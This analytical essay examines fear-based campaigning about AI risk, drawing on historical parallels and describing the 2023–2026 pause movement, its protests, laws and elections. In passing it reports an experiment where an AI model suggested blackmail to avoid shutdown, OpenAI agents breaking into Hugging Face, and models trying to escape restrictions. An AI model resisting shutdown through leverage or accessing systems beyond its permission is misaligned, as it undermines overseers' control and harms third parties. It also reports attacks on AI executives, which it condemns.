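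Warnings about AI most resemble those about the atomic bomb in 1945 in who gives them and how people may respond. Some of the scientists who know AI best say it could be catastrophic, though the atomic scientists could point to two destroyed cities. A foreign rival is also trying to build AI, and most Americans in the CBS poll thought their country must develop it faster than China. More fear could strengthen their support for a joint agreement, or it could convince them that the United States has to win the race. Campaigners cannot assume that people who accept their description of the danger will also accept their remedy.

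The nuclear freeze campaign is the closer parallel to public opinion on AI. Most people told pollsters they supported a freeze, just as most now say they support safety rules for AI. Another frightening film might add little to that support, especially if a president appears afterwards to say that the companies have signed an accord. But freeze campaigners had a single demand that could be put on a ballot, while people who worry about AI are still choosing among several.

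Fallout is the best precedent for the strategy that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. They hope worry about jobs and children will build concern about AI, roughly as fear of strontium-90 built opposition to nuclear weapons. That fear drew in parents who might have ignored a lecture on nuclear strategy, and a treaty followed. But the treaty dealt with the harm that had upset people and let weapons development continue out of public view. A law that protects teenagers from harmful chatbots could similarly calm the public while companies go on building systems they may not be able to control.

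The ozone case is the most encouraging parallel to AI, because regulators would again have only a few large companies to deal with. But those companies are in a very different position from DuPont, which could sell its customers a replacement chemical and for which CFCs were a small part of the business. OpenAI and Anthropic exist to build more capable AI. They could sell safer or narrower systems for many purposes, but investors have funded them to build something much more ambitious.

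## What fear can cost a campaign

In the campaigns over nuclear weapons and the ozone layer, fear sometimes helped and sometimes pushed people towards a different remedy from the one campaigners wanted. A campaigner on AI might still decide to frighten people, on roughly this argument:

1. Advanced AI really could cause a catastrophe.
2. Telling people the truth about it will frighten them, and frightened people will act.
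3. What they do will make policy better.
4. No other appeal would achieve as much at a lower cost.

A campaign could be right about the danger, and right that frightened people act, and still win a bad law or do less good than a gentler campaign would have.

### Whether an honest warning is manipulative

A doctor who tells a patient that a lump is probably cancer will frighten him, but she isn't manipulating him if she believes it. He needs the news to decide what to do. She would wrong him if she said "probably" when she thought the chance was one in twenty, or if she called the lump a bit of swelling to spare his feelings.

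By the same standard, a campaigner who thinks AI could kill everyone may say so if she gives her honest odds and admits that informed people disagree. If she talks only about jobs because extinction does badly in message tests, she may mislead people about how serious she thinks the danger is. They may find out, and outsiders are already suspicious. In a survey of AI safety experts reported by Transformer, former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo said that outside observers find it hard to know how far to trust the field's stated motives.

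This is a good defence against the charge of manipulation, but it does not show that the warning is worth giving in its most frightening form. Sincere people can be wrong, and a sincere false alarm may damage trust as much as a cynical one.

### Tornado warnings that come to nothing

The best data on false alarms come from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are not followed by a tornado. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. They estimated that, other things being equal, a tornado would kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more where the rate was one standard deviation higher. Presumably people who had sheltered for nothing several times were slower to do it again.

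Survey results are less consistent. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) reports four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, who thought the warnings were more accurate than they are. Their estimates of the false alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate in their county, which did not predict whether they took shelter. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* also found that people did not know their local rate, but there the rate did predict how they responded to a warning. People may lose the habit of sheltering without being able to say how often the warnings have been wrong. Or areas with many false alarms may differ in some way the researchers missed, such as having flimsier houses. The effect is probably real, since deaths are a more objective measure than survey answers, but its size is uncertain.

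Tornado forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but when they did, they missed more storms and gave people less time to take cover, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and late warnings have about equal effects on casualties, so forecasters would have to get better at forecasting to save lives, rather than just issue warnings more or less readily.

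Obeying a tornado warning takes perhaps half an hour in the basement, so it makes sense even if three in four warnings are wrong. A long halt to AI development would require a far greater sacrifice, such as delayed medical research. It might also prevent a far greater loss, but people can reasonably ask for better evidence before they accept that sacrifice.

Campaigners on AI also cannot build a record of correct extinction warnings, so people will judge them on smaller claims, especially those with dates. The scenario *AI 2027* has a year in its title, and if 2028 looks ordinary, many people will consider the scenario refuted, whatever caveats came with it.

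### Y2K, and prevention that looks like a false alarm

A warning can also seem false because people heeded it. Many older computers stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might have read the year 2000 as 1900. Experts feared that this fault, known as Y2K, would shut down power companies, ground airlines and delay pension payments. The United States spent about $100 billion on repairs, and Slate recounts estimates of $300 billion to $500 billion for the whole world. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

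We would expect a quiet New Year in 2000 if the Y2K repairs had worked, but also if the fault had never been very dangerous. Countries that made few repairs provide better evidence. Russia and South Korea had little trouble, which suggests the danger was exaggerated. But The Conversation argues that software companies had distributed their fixes worldwide, which protected people who had not prepared.

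*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, concluded that the threat had been real and the American spending necessary. But the committee was judging a cause it had promoted for almost two years, and even it found the lack of trouble abroad "somewhat surprising". It also reported that forecasters in late 1998 and early 1999 had expected 2–3% of the chips built into other equipment to fail. By the end of 1999, tests pointed to 0.001%, which made the forecast at least 2,000 times too high.

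The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, judged most of the worldwide spending on Y2K unproductive or at least misdirected. Leon Kappelman, who had worked on the preparations, gave Slate his own estimate that 80–90% of the money was well spent. Quiggin's *Y2K*, written twenty-five years after the scare, describes the dispute as unsettled because there was almost no serious research on whether the repairs were worth their cost. Repairing the systems that ran power grids and banks was very probably sensible, but many small businesses could have waited to see what broke.

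Fear did help get computers ready for Y2K. Soon after the date change, Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, observed that there might have been serious disruption without the media hype, which had spurred much of the progress made in the final six months. But television commentators quickly decided that the experts had duped everyone, and people who had worried about Y2K stopped talking about it.

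Some of the harm fell on people who had nothing to do with the Y2K warning. According to Quiggin's *An echo of Y2K* (2009), most climate sceptics had gone along with the preparations, but once the date had passed they began to cite Y2K as proof that experts invent disasters. One organisation, the IPA, was doing so by 15 January 2000.

Campaigners on AI could face the same problem if they succeed. Suppose a law forces companies to slow down and no catastrophe follows. The companies will complain about the money they lost, and the campaigners will have no disaster to cite as evidence of the danger. Their case would be stronger if the law also required independent testers to publish the dangerous faults they found and what those faults caused when left unfixed in a test environment.

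### Remedies that do harm

Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted famine and argued that the United States should have pressed India to sterilise all men with three or more children. Ehrlich called this "coercion in a good cause". In 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, suspended civil liberties, and her government set high targets for sterilisation. Some officials withheld wages, licences or ration cards until people agreed to be sterilised. Doctors sterilised more than eight million people in one year. Meanwhile, better crop varieties and more fertiliser were raising India's harvests, and the famines Ehrlich had predicted there did not happen.

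India had promoted family planning since the early 1950s and was already paying people to be sterilised before Ehrlich's book appeared, so the book did not create the programme. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) blames the programme on readers of another alarming book, *The Limits to Growth* (1972), but it mentions India only in passing and gives no evidence. The general alarm about population probably mattered more than any one book, because it made coercion look responsible to officials in Delhi and to some of their foreign donors.

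Opponents of nuclear power provide a less extreme example. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany closed eight reactors within months and the last three in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Japan has officially attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima, although the evacuation killed many more.

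Germany was also building wind and solar power quickly, so the closures slowed its move away from coal but did not reverse it. In the United States, rising construction costs had led power companies to cancel many reactors even before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Opponents of nuclear power therefore deserve only part of the blame for the coal that countries burned instead. But their campaign shows how people can focus on a frightening danger and neglect a familiar one that kills more.

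Landau-Taylor fears that a government convinced of AI's power will develop it for the military, as he says the American government has done with every powerful technology for a century. President Trump's response to the warnings partly supports this. When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, Trump rejected it because he thought America should lead the AI race, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). But companies still do most AI development.

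Landau-Taylor also objects to the surveillance needed to enforce a worldwide ban. Yudkowsky would lift the ban only after scientists had greatly increased human intelligence, which Landau-Taylor thinks would take at least fifty years. In that time, a government could abuse its power to inspect every large computer. A frightened public may not look closely at such powers, so campaigners who use fear have an extra duty to ask for measures that a later government can reverse. Ending India's sterilisation drive did not restore fertility to many of the people it had sterilised.

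### Despair

ACT UP lost members when they stopped believing they could save their friends. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change. More than half agreed that humanity was doomed, and over 45% said their feelings about the climate affected their daily lives.

Distressed people can still act. In a study of 32 countries, Charles Ogunbode and colleagues found that people with stronger negative feelings about climate change had worse mental wellbeing almost everywhere. In most of the countries, these people also did more for the environment in their daily lives, though the link with activism appeared in fewer countries. These are correlations, so they cannot show whether the distress caused the action. But a campaign might get useful work out of people while making them miserable, which harms them even if nobody drops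 out.

People who worry about AI now discuss despair openly. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published an essay that presented "death with dignity" as the new strategy of his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He thought that humanity would almost certainly fail, but he urged readers to keep improving its chances, however slightly. His reasoning is sound, since cutting a risk from 99% to 98% saves as many lives on average as cutting it from 50% to 49%. But many people would find it much harder to give up their weekends to cut a risk from 99% to 98%. Nobody seems to have measured how such messages affect AI campaigners, including how long they keep working.

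### Whether AI risk is becoming a party issue

Climate change became a partisan issue in the United States, and Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that campaigners on AI need to avoid this "at all costs". Worry about AI may already be splitting along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Only about a quarter of American adults call themselves liberal, so a 19-point rise among them would add about five points to the national figure, which may be why that figure has changed so little.

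Extinction warnings are probably not the main cause of the divide. If they had put conservatives off, conservatives should have become less worried. The parties have also moved apart on other questions about AI, such as its effect on jobs. In Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% to 75% among Democrats in two years, while it stayed near 70% among Republicans.

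| More concerned than excited | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

Another possible explanation is Trump's support for AI. Republicans were still more concerned than Democrats in 2024, a year after the first big wave of extinction warnings. The gap closed in 2025, after Trump had returned to office and begun to promote AI. People tend to trust a technology more when their own party's president favours it, and less when the other party's does. Concern about the environment may have contributed too. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats and about four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment. The share of Democrats was up from about half in 2025.

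The size of the partisan divide over AI depends on the question. In a September 2026 Politico poll of 2,064 adults, reported by The Blaze, 17% of voters on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Including those who saw a significant or moderate risk, the totals were 61% on the right and 72% on the left. The gap was slightly larger on pausing development, which 44% on the right and 58% on the left supported. A YouGov survey the same month found a wider gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

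Politicians have not yet divided neatly by party over AI. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, headlined the same forum on AI in Washington in September. Allies like Bannon could help campaigners reach conservative voters who would ignore a warning from Sanders.

### Whether the warnings advertised AI

Landau-Taylor's most serious charge is that people who warned about AI helped create the companies they now want to restrain. Peter Thiel, the first investor in the AI company DeepMind, had donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, another major funder of work on AI risk, was also an early investor in DeepMind. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference, and within months they co-founded OpenAI with others. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which funds much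 of the work on AI risk, gave OpenAI $30 million. Until 2022, leaders of the effective altruism movement openly helped AI companies recruit.

Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he raised this danger with two leading figures, one of them the head of MIRI. Both agreed that publicity might speed up AI development, but neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm.

The personal links are strong evidence that the warnings influenced who founded these companies and why, but weaker evidence that AI would have advanced much more slowly without the warnings. Neural networks began to win major image-recognition contests in 2012, and large technology companies had commercial reasons to invest. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the later rush of investment. Still, a difference of even a year or two would matter a great deal if the danger is as great as the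 people giving the warnings believed.

The law professor Ryan Calo argued in Undark in 2023 that a statement on extinction signed by many AI executives also worked as marketing, although he thought most of the signatories were sincere. If customers and governments believed the statement, they might fear being left behind without AI. It also required little of the companies, whereas fixing biased or error-prone products would take money and staff.

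These charges apply mainly to warnings aimed at investors, engineers and officials, because frightened members of the general public are not going to start AI companies. Mass campaigns could still have a similar effect through governments if voters who learn how powerful AI may become decide that their own country must have it first.

### Threats and violence

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of an alleged threat by an activist. According to Transformer, the activist was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, a group opposed to superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both responded by condemning violence.

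Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

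Campaign groups have also tried to distance themselves from violent language. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, who now runs the AI Risk Network, about two weeks after hiring him to work on public engagement. Clips had surfaced in which he said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down AI companies' labs. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI development down. PauseAI forbids its members from breaking the law, even peacefully.

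Two or three incidents cannot show that extinction warnings make people violent, especially when tens of millions of people have heard the warnings without becoming violent. Transformer points out that decades of frightening climate messages have led to few attacks on oil executives, and suggests that an organised movement gives angry people an alternative to violence. There is still reason to worry, because someone who is certain that a few named people are about to kill everyone may think violence is justified, and a campaign cannot control who hears its message. A single killing could discredit peaceful campaigners for years.

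Replacing fear with anger would not remove the risk of violence. Within two days of the petrol bomb, police arrested two more people, reportedly unconnected to the first suspect, for shooting at Altman's house. Many of the social media users who cheered the attack seemed to be angry at rich executives in general. Groups that appeal to fear or anger can reduce the risk by talking about companies and laws more than individuals, and by stating the odds honestly.

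### Nearer harms, anger and hope

Campaigners could reduce several of these problems by talking about harms that AI is already causing. They could prove their claims, so they would be less likely to raise false alarms, and they could test a remedy on a small scale. Sherman, whose main concern is extinction, told Transformer that campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination".

Climate campaigners did something similar when they linked traffic fumes to global warming. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement could hold many different groups because they all wanted to limit warming. AI's critics have no such goal in common. A screenwriter may want protection from AI scripts and a homeowner may want a data centre to go elsewhere, and both could succeed while companies keep building more powerful systems. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist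 who now works on AI safety, also fears that passionate allies who understand AI poorly would take over. He cites the argument about data centres' water use as an example of how hard it is for the two sides to agree even on facts.

PauseAI US tries to avoid this by choosing its demand first. De Simone says it welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they support the group's proposed solutions. Whether this works depends on the demand, and some popular demands would do little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

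| Demand | Nearer benefit | Effect on the risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Age limits for chatbots | Protects some teenagers | Very little |
| Retraining for workers | Helps people find new jobs | None |
| Making companies pay for harm | Compensates victims | Encourages caution, but nobody could sue after an extinction |
| Independent tests before release | Catches some harmful products | Useful if testers look for dangerous behaviour, but misses models that companies use only internally |
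| A pause on the most powerful models | May slow job losses | Buys time, if other countries also pause |

A modest law might also make a stronger one easier to pass later by creating an agency with trained inspectors. Or legislators might decide that they have dealt with AI and move on, as they did with nuclear weapons after the test ban. Nobody can be sure which is more likely. Campaigners can improve the chances of a stronger law by pushing for the first one to address the larger risk, for example by requiring companies to report when a model tries to escape its restrictions.

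Anger may recruit protesters better than fear, but it may also lead people to punish a company without making AI safer. Hope avoids most of the drawbacks of fear, though it can also reassure people who ought to be worried. If Johanna's results hold up with other articles, a campaign for a federal regulator has little reason to choose a frightening message over a hopeful one. A campaign for a pause may need a frightening message, and would have to decide whether the extra support is worth the risks.

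## The movement to slow AI development, 2023 to 2026

Before 2023, people who worried about an AI catastrophe talked to researchers, officials and rich donors, and seldom tried to frighten the public. They have since tried open letters, new laws, hunger strikes, marches and paid videos. In 2026, their warnings coincided with real incidents.

### Experts and insiders

Wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade to persuade elite institutions to take AI risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. People trained with that money went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and government.

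This approach got results. Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute, which hired staff from leading companies to test their models, and other countries copied it. Transformer also credits advocates inside regulatory bodies with some of the testing and transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. But President Trump cancelled his predecessor's order on AI, and the EU has delayed parts of its act. These measures were probably easier to cancel or delay because few voters had asked for them.

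### The two statements of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the newest model behind ChatGPT. More than 30,000 people signed, including business people and writers, so the science magazine Shaastra's description of them all as AI researchers is doubtful. No leading company paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

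In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, which, unlike the pause letter, contained no request that they stop any of their work.

Governments responded to the warnings. In November 2023, Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. They promised to study the danger together but made no commitment to limit development.

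### One veto and three state laws

SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, was the first serious attempt in the United States at a binding law on catastrophic AI risk. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and face lawsuits if they failed to take reasonable care and their model caused a disaster.

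The researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The legislature passed it by a wide margin, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes.

Wiener returned with a milder bill, SB 53, which dropped the shutdown requirement and the new grounds for lawsuits. Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill. In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, which the governor signed that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.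 Colorado's 2024 AI law, whose sponsors included Manny Rutinel, mainly concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending.

All three laws passed before any AI protest had drawn more than a few dozen people, so street protest can hardly have been the reason. Legislators, experts and advocacy groups were mainly responsible, and one AI company helped in California. The two laws on catastrophic risk mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, and neither requires them to slow down.

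### Taking the argument to the public

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. The following month the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The proposed ban had no end date, unlike the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, including Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

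A few campaigners went on hunger strike because they wanted to do something harder to ignore than sign a statement. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and lived on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held their strikes outside Google DeepMind in London. Sheremet told Dazed (2025) that he had left a master's course in AI after deciding that "the main problem is not technical". Several news outlets covered the strikes, but neither company responded, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026).

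Other groups paid for attention. ControlAI is a British organisation that lobbies for limits on the most powerful AI. The videos on its own YouTube channel got about 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A video it paid an established creator to make got 1.6 million views, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. An episode it sponsored on the popular channel SciShow got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects of this kind and plans to spend $100,000 a month. In Berkeley, the Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their posts to be about AI's effects on society.

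Trusted presenters get warnings about AI seen, but they do not always believe them. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. Competition for viewers also rewards frightening titles. Drew Spartz made a video about an experiment in which an AI model suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. It flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. The title had some basis in the research, but someone who saw only the title could easily think an AI had killed somebody. View counts also don't show whether anyone went on to call a legislator or join a group.

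### What the protest groups want

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. It wants a temporary halt to development of the most powerful systems under international rules, and it keeps its protests legal. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, PauseAI says that Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner founded Stop AI in 2024 because PauseAI's leaders would not let them break the law. Stop AI members blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and one interrupted an effective altruism conference to call a speaker with a role at Anthropic a murderer.

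Trazzi leads Stop the AI Race, whose one demand is that the head of each major AI company publicly commit to a pause if all the others credibly do the same. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support such a pause, according to Financial Express (2026). But a chief executive risks little by making this promise if he expects at least one competitor to refuse.

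Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, founded Pull the Plug in Britain around the start of 2026. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that the group wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how companies develop AI. An assembly might choose a pause, or something that does nothing about extinction. The group has about 300 members, mostly aged 20 to 40, and favours direct action such as interrupting industry events. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, thinks such tactics are "extremely counterproductive".

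ControlAI focuses more on politicians. It says more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties support its call for stronger safeguards, according to International Business Times UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament*.

Some of these campaigns' money comes from the industry they oppose. An anonymous funder who works in AI backs Pull the Plug. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the most influential donors to AI safety work, were early investors in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the Inquirer that many people in AI safety may be too close to the companies to propose anything that would really hurt them. The marches outside Anthropic suggest that the protest groups, at least, are willing to criticise the company.

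### How many people marched

In May 2024 a WIRED reporter found about 20 PauseAI protesters outside a government department in London. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*, someone asked the crowd when they wanted safe AI, and one protester suggested "Later?" Another PauseAI protest in London in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people.

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug led a march past the London offices of several AI companies. PauseAI (2026) said that more than 300 people took part and called it the largest protest ever specifically about AI. Protesters marched in San Francisco in March and July. PauseAI UK marched through London again in November, and Yeni Şafak reported a turnout of "hundreds", based on a report by the Anadolu news agency.

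| Date | Place | Turnout | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | London | About 20 | WIRED |
| Summer 2025 | London | A few dozen | Transformer |
| February 2026 | London | About 300 at the peak; 500 over the whole day | Estimate in Transformer; Pull the Plug |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Trazzi, the organiser |
| July 2026 | San Francisco | About 400 | Not named by Financial Express |
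| November 2026 | London | Hundreds | Anadolu |

The marches grew quickly from almost nothing, but they are tiny compared with the number of people who say they are worried. If 73% of the San Francisco Bay Area's roughly six million adults are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, as in Quinnipiac's national poll, the July march drew about one in every 11,000 concerned adults. Many people never march for anything, so a low figure is normal, but this one is low even for a new cause. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, once said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

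Employees of AI companies could take part in a less demanding way, by signing an open letter dated 28 July, which gathered more than 1,100 signatures. The signatories are a small share of the workforce, but one engineer's signature may influence a chief executive more than one marcher does.

### Marching for different reasons

Transformer found that people at the February march often brought up data centres and water. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come because AI companies were copying work like theirs, and one had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, while another speaker hardly mentioned AI and talked about the power of large companies. Afterwards, dozens of people discussed strategy in a Bloomsbury church hall, according to Real Media's *Pull the plug*.

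The mixture of causes helped to bring out a record crowd, but it put off at least one person who had come because of extinction. The post *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* criticizes the march for feeling like "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing", with a few references to extinction lost among the other causes. Anton Leicht had warned of something similar, that a broad coalition might drop extinction from its demands, though speakers at this march still mentioned it.

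The protesters whom Anadolu interviewed in November all talked about superintelligence or extinction. The events of the summer may have changed people's reasons for marching. Another possible explanation is that PauseAI UK organised the November march without the groups that had brought other concerns in February, and that Anadolu quoted only three people.

The alliance is broader in signed declarations than in street protests. Bannon, Bernie Sanders, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck all endorsed a declaration that calls for keeping people in charge of AI and holding companies accountable, as did labour unions. The declaration's principles are broad, and its signatories have not had to choose between a pause, a ban on data centres and protection for artists.

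### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

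Two Anthropic researchers publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads work there on giving AI the right aims, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, but that current models could not cause extinction, International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports. Samuel Marks called the posts "very worth reading", according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026).

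Coxon was hard to dismiss as a salesman because he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left before he was entitled to any of its shares. He also said that executives toned down their language in the press but admitted their fear in private. His statement was like one of the calm people in the smoke-filled room standing up and saying that the others were frightened too.

His evidence supported less than the headline suggested. He told the news site Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but was worried about what it might do as the pressure grew. His resignation also doesn't show that his colleagues' estimates are right. His colleagues know the technology well, but people who think AI is extremely dangerous may be more likely to take a job at Anthropic.

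### Why more people joined

PauseAI's weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. They reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to an October Guardian article reposted by Formosa Deportiva. The figures seem to come from PauseAI itself.

The incident and the warning both seem to have brought people in, but the warning brought in many more. It gave them a date, two companies to blame and a witness who had given up money to speak. But Coxon cited the break-in, and The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) describes his message as the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from inside the industry. He may have had a greater effect than earlier insiders because AI agents had just done something alarming. PauseAI's protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week may also have attracted some of the volunteers.

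Neither the break-in nor Coxon can explain the earlier growth. The San Francisco march on 11 July was about twice the size of the one in March, and it took place five days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Better organisation is a likely reason, since Trazzi had already run one march with the same simple demand. Layoffs may also have contributed. Technology companies had already cut more than 120,000 jobs that year, and some marchers complained about losing work. In London, the big increase came when PauseAI joined with Pull the Plug and other groups.

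PauseAI came out of years of earlier argument that had not produced a surge on its own. Because it already existed, a person whom Coxon frightened in September 2026 could find a local group the same evening. Gay newspapers and organisations played a similar role for ACT UP after the Supreme Court's ruling in 1986. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because nobody can observe how people would have responded to the same warning without the groups.

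The American election probably had little effect on PauseAI's sign-ups, because the group has branches in 17 countries and sign-ups peaked in a week with a much more obvious cause. The election helped the campaigns against data centres more, because it gave people in dozens of places something to vote on.

Sign-ups rose while the share of people who told pollsters they feared losing control of AI stayed near 60%. A few hundred volunteers are too few to show up in a national poll, and many of them had probably been worried already. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender in London, told The Guardian that the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's warning had alarmed her, and she joined Pull the Plug. In October she filmed two other members as they interrupted a technology industry dinner. She wanted to show people "that they don't have to feel powerless". Her response is close to what Witte's model predicts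 for frightened people who find something they can do, but she is only one person, and reporters rarely interview people who respond to fear by avoiding the news.

It is unclear how many of the new volunteers stayed. If most of the 681 had become regular protesters, the November march in London might have been much larger than the one in February, but "hundreds" is too vague to show whether it was.

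### The midterm elections

Two networks of political funds fought over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation. Public First wanted stricter rules, and its donors included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Both had money from people who build AI, so neither represented the protesters outside AI companies' offices.

Their biggest fight was over Bores, the New York legislator known for AI safety, who ran in a Manhattan Democratic primary for Congress in June. Fortune (2026) reports that groups in favour of AI safety spent $19 million to support him, while Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote and promised not to take his cues from either side. The loss does not show that voters wanted weaker AI rules, because Lasher also talked about protecting children and jobs from AI.

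The victory was awkward for Leading the Future. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and a donor to the group, dropped a planned $25 million gift after employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races.

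On 3 November voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future and 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. These totals are weak evidence of public opinion, because Leading the Future chose many candidates in safe seats. Wiener and Rutinel, who helped write state AI laws, both won seats in the House of Representatives, which matters more to the movement than the totals. Giugni found that protest needs political allies, and AI campaigners now have more of them. Senator Jon Ossoff mentioned human extinction in his victory speech in Georgia.

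Local votes on data centres are a cleaner test, because people voted on the issue rather than on a candidate. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the side opposed to development won 40 of 41 contests. In Trenton, Ohio, 80% voted to ban large data centres. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists the reasons people gave, mainly electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and secretive officials. None of these reasons is about superintelligence. Most Ohio projects that already have permits will still go ahead.

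Surveys differed widely on how much AI mattered to voters. The Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI was the main reason for only 1% of votes, the lowest of any option. But Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in an NBC News exit poll called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. Cygnal seems to have asked for the single most important issue, while NBC let voters rate several as important. If so, many voters cared about data centres, but few put AI ahead of the cost of living.

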